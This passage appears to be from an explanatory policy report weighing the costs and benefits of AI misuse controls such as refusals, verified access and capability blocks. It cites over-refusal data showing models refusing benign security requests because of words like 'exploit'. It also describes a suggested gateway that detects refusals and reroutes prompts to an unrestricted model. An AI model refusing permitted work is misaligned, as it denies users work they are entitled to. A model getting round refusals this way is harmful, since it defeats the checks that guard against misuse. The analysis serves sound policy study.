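Verified access depends just as heavily on the other controls, because once a developer lifts a block, it can rely only on the member's promise and its own monitoring. Anthropic requires human review of automated flags by default in its Cyber Verification Program. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet support that review, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with a special exemption from its data-retention rules. A member firm that wants to use its access for customers must also name a company officer who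 signs off on the security commitments.

### Signs that a control only burdens compliant users

A developer can look for several measurable signs:

- Legitimate use of the restricted feature falls, but reports from victims and outside investigators show no change in the harm.
- Experts who review a random sample of blocked requests find that almost all are harmless, and that the few harmful ones ask for help that free tools give just as well.
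- Verified professionals meet more blocks per request than new, anonymous accounts do.
- The black-market price of working access stays the same after the control begins.
- Refusals depend on vocabulary. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests without them.
- Customers set up ways around the control. Cisco Talos suggests a gateway that detects refusals and sends those prompts to a smaller model without restrictions.

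Cisco Talos also advises security teams to record their own refusal rates. These teams can see extra work that the developer can't, such as an analyst finishing a job by hand after a refusal. But they can't see the attacks that refusals prevented, so their figures leave the benefits of refusals out of the calculation.

No single sign is conclusive. Harm that stays level after a new control might have risen without it. Attacks rose in the United States, for example, while Britain's advertising campaign held British attacks flat. A developer can get better evidence by blocking one type of request before a similar one and comparing the two. It should decide in advance what result would make it remove the block. Otherwise it can treat a fall in harm as success and a rise as proof that it needs a stricter control.

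### Harms that are too rare or too large to average

The calculation for hacking works because break-ins are common enough to estimate. An engineered pandemic is harder to estimate because it may never happen, or it may happen once and outweigh every other item in the calculation. A developer can instead work out how much the control would have to lower the risk of a pandemic to be worth its cost.

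Suppose a block on advanced virology costs researchers $50 million a year, and an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The block is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by at least 1 in 200,000. Past experience can't show whether it does, because ruling out a yearly risk of that size with 95 per cent confidence would take about 600,000 years without an incident. A developer can therefore treat a lack of observed harm as a warning sign that a block on spam may not be worthwhile, but can learn almost nothing from it about a block on pathogen design.

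This reasoning could justify almost any restriction, because a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous harm can still be large. One safeguard is to check whether the restriction would worsen an equally large harm. If natural pandemics have a 2 per cent chance each year of causing the same $10 trillion of damage, and the block slows vaccine research enough to make that damage 0.1 per cent worse, it costs another $200 million a year. To break even, the block would then have to lower the risk of an engineered pandemic by 1 in 40,000, five times the reduction needed before.

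Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting an ability is warranted when the possible harm is high, other measures are insufficient and a targeted method exists. They describe two researchers who reversed the toxicity setting in a drug-discovery model. A 2015 MacBook produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins in a few hours, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the model from public data and software, so if one company had refused to help, someone else could still have repeated the work. Screening orders for chemical synthesis could stop an attack later, whichever model had designed the molecule.

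Developers also have less room for trial and error when a harm is irreversible. A developer can loosen a strict block on a hosted model a month later, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If an ability is dangerous enough, the developer should choose a control before releasing the weights.

### Costs that the provider does not bear

The $1.8 million and $0.6 million in the hacking case are costs to society as a whole. The developer bears only a small part of each, so the choice that is best for it can be worse for society. Suppose each misuse of its model costs it $200 in reputation, and wrongful blocks cost it $30,000 a month in cancelled subscriptions. Stopping 900 harmful requests saves the developer $180,000, so it keeps the block. It would keep the block even at 90 per cent displacement, when the block leaves society worse off, because the press blames another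 company for the attacks that moved to that company's model.

If each misuse costs the developer only $20, the block saves the developer $18,000, so the developer has a reason to drop a control worth $1.2 million a month to everyone. Victims who have no contract with the developer, such as the patients of a hospital that an intruder shuts down, can't put pressure on it by canceling a subscription.

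Curl and Rozenshtein add that the timing of a control affects who bears the burden first. Developers pay for prevention at first and usually pass the cost on to their customers. If the law applies only after harm occurs, victims suffer the losses first and may never get compensation, especially if they can't afford a lawyer or each has lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. If a developer published its estimates of displacement and wrongful blocks, victims and the regulators who act for them could check whether it had counted their losses.
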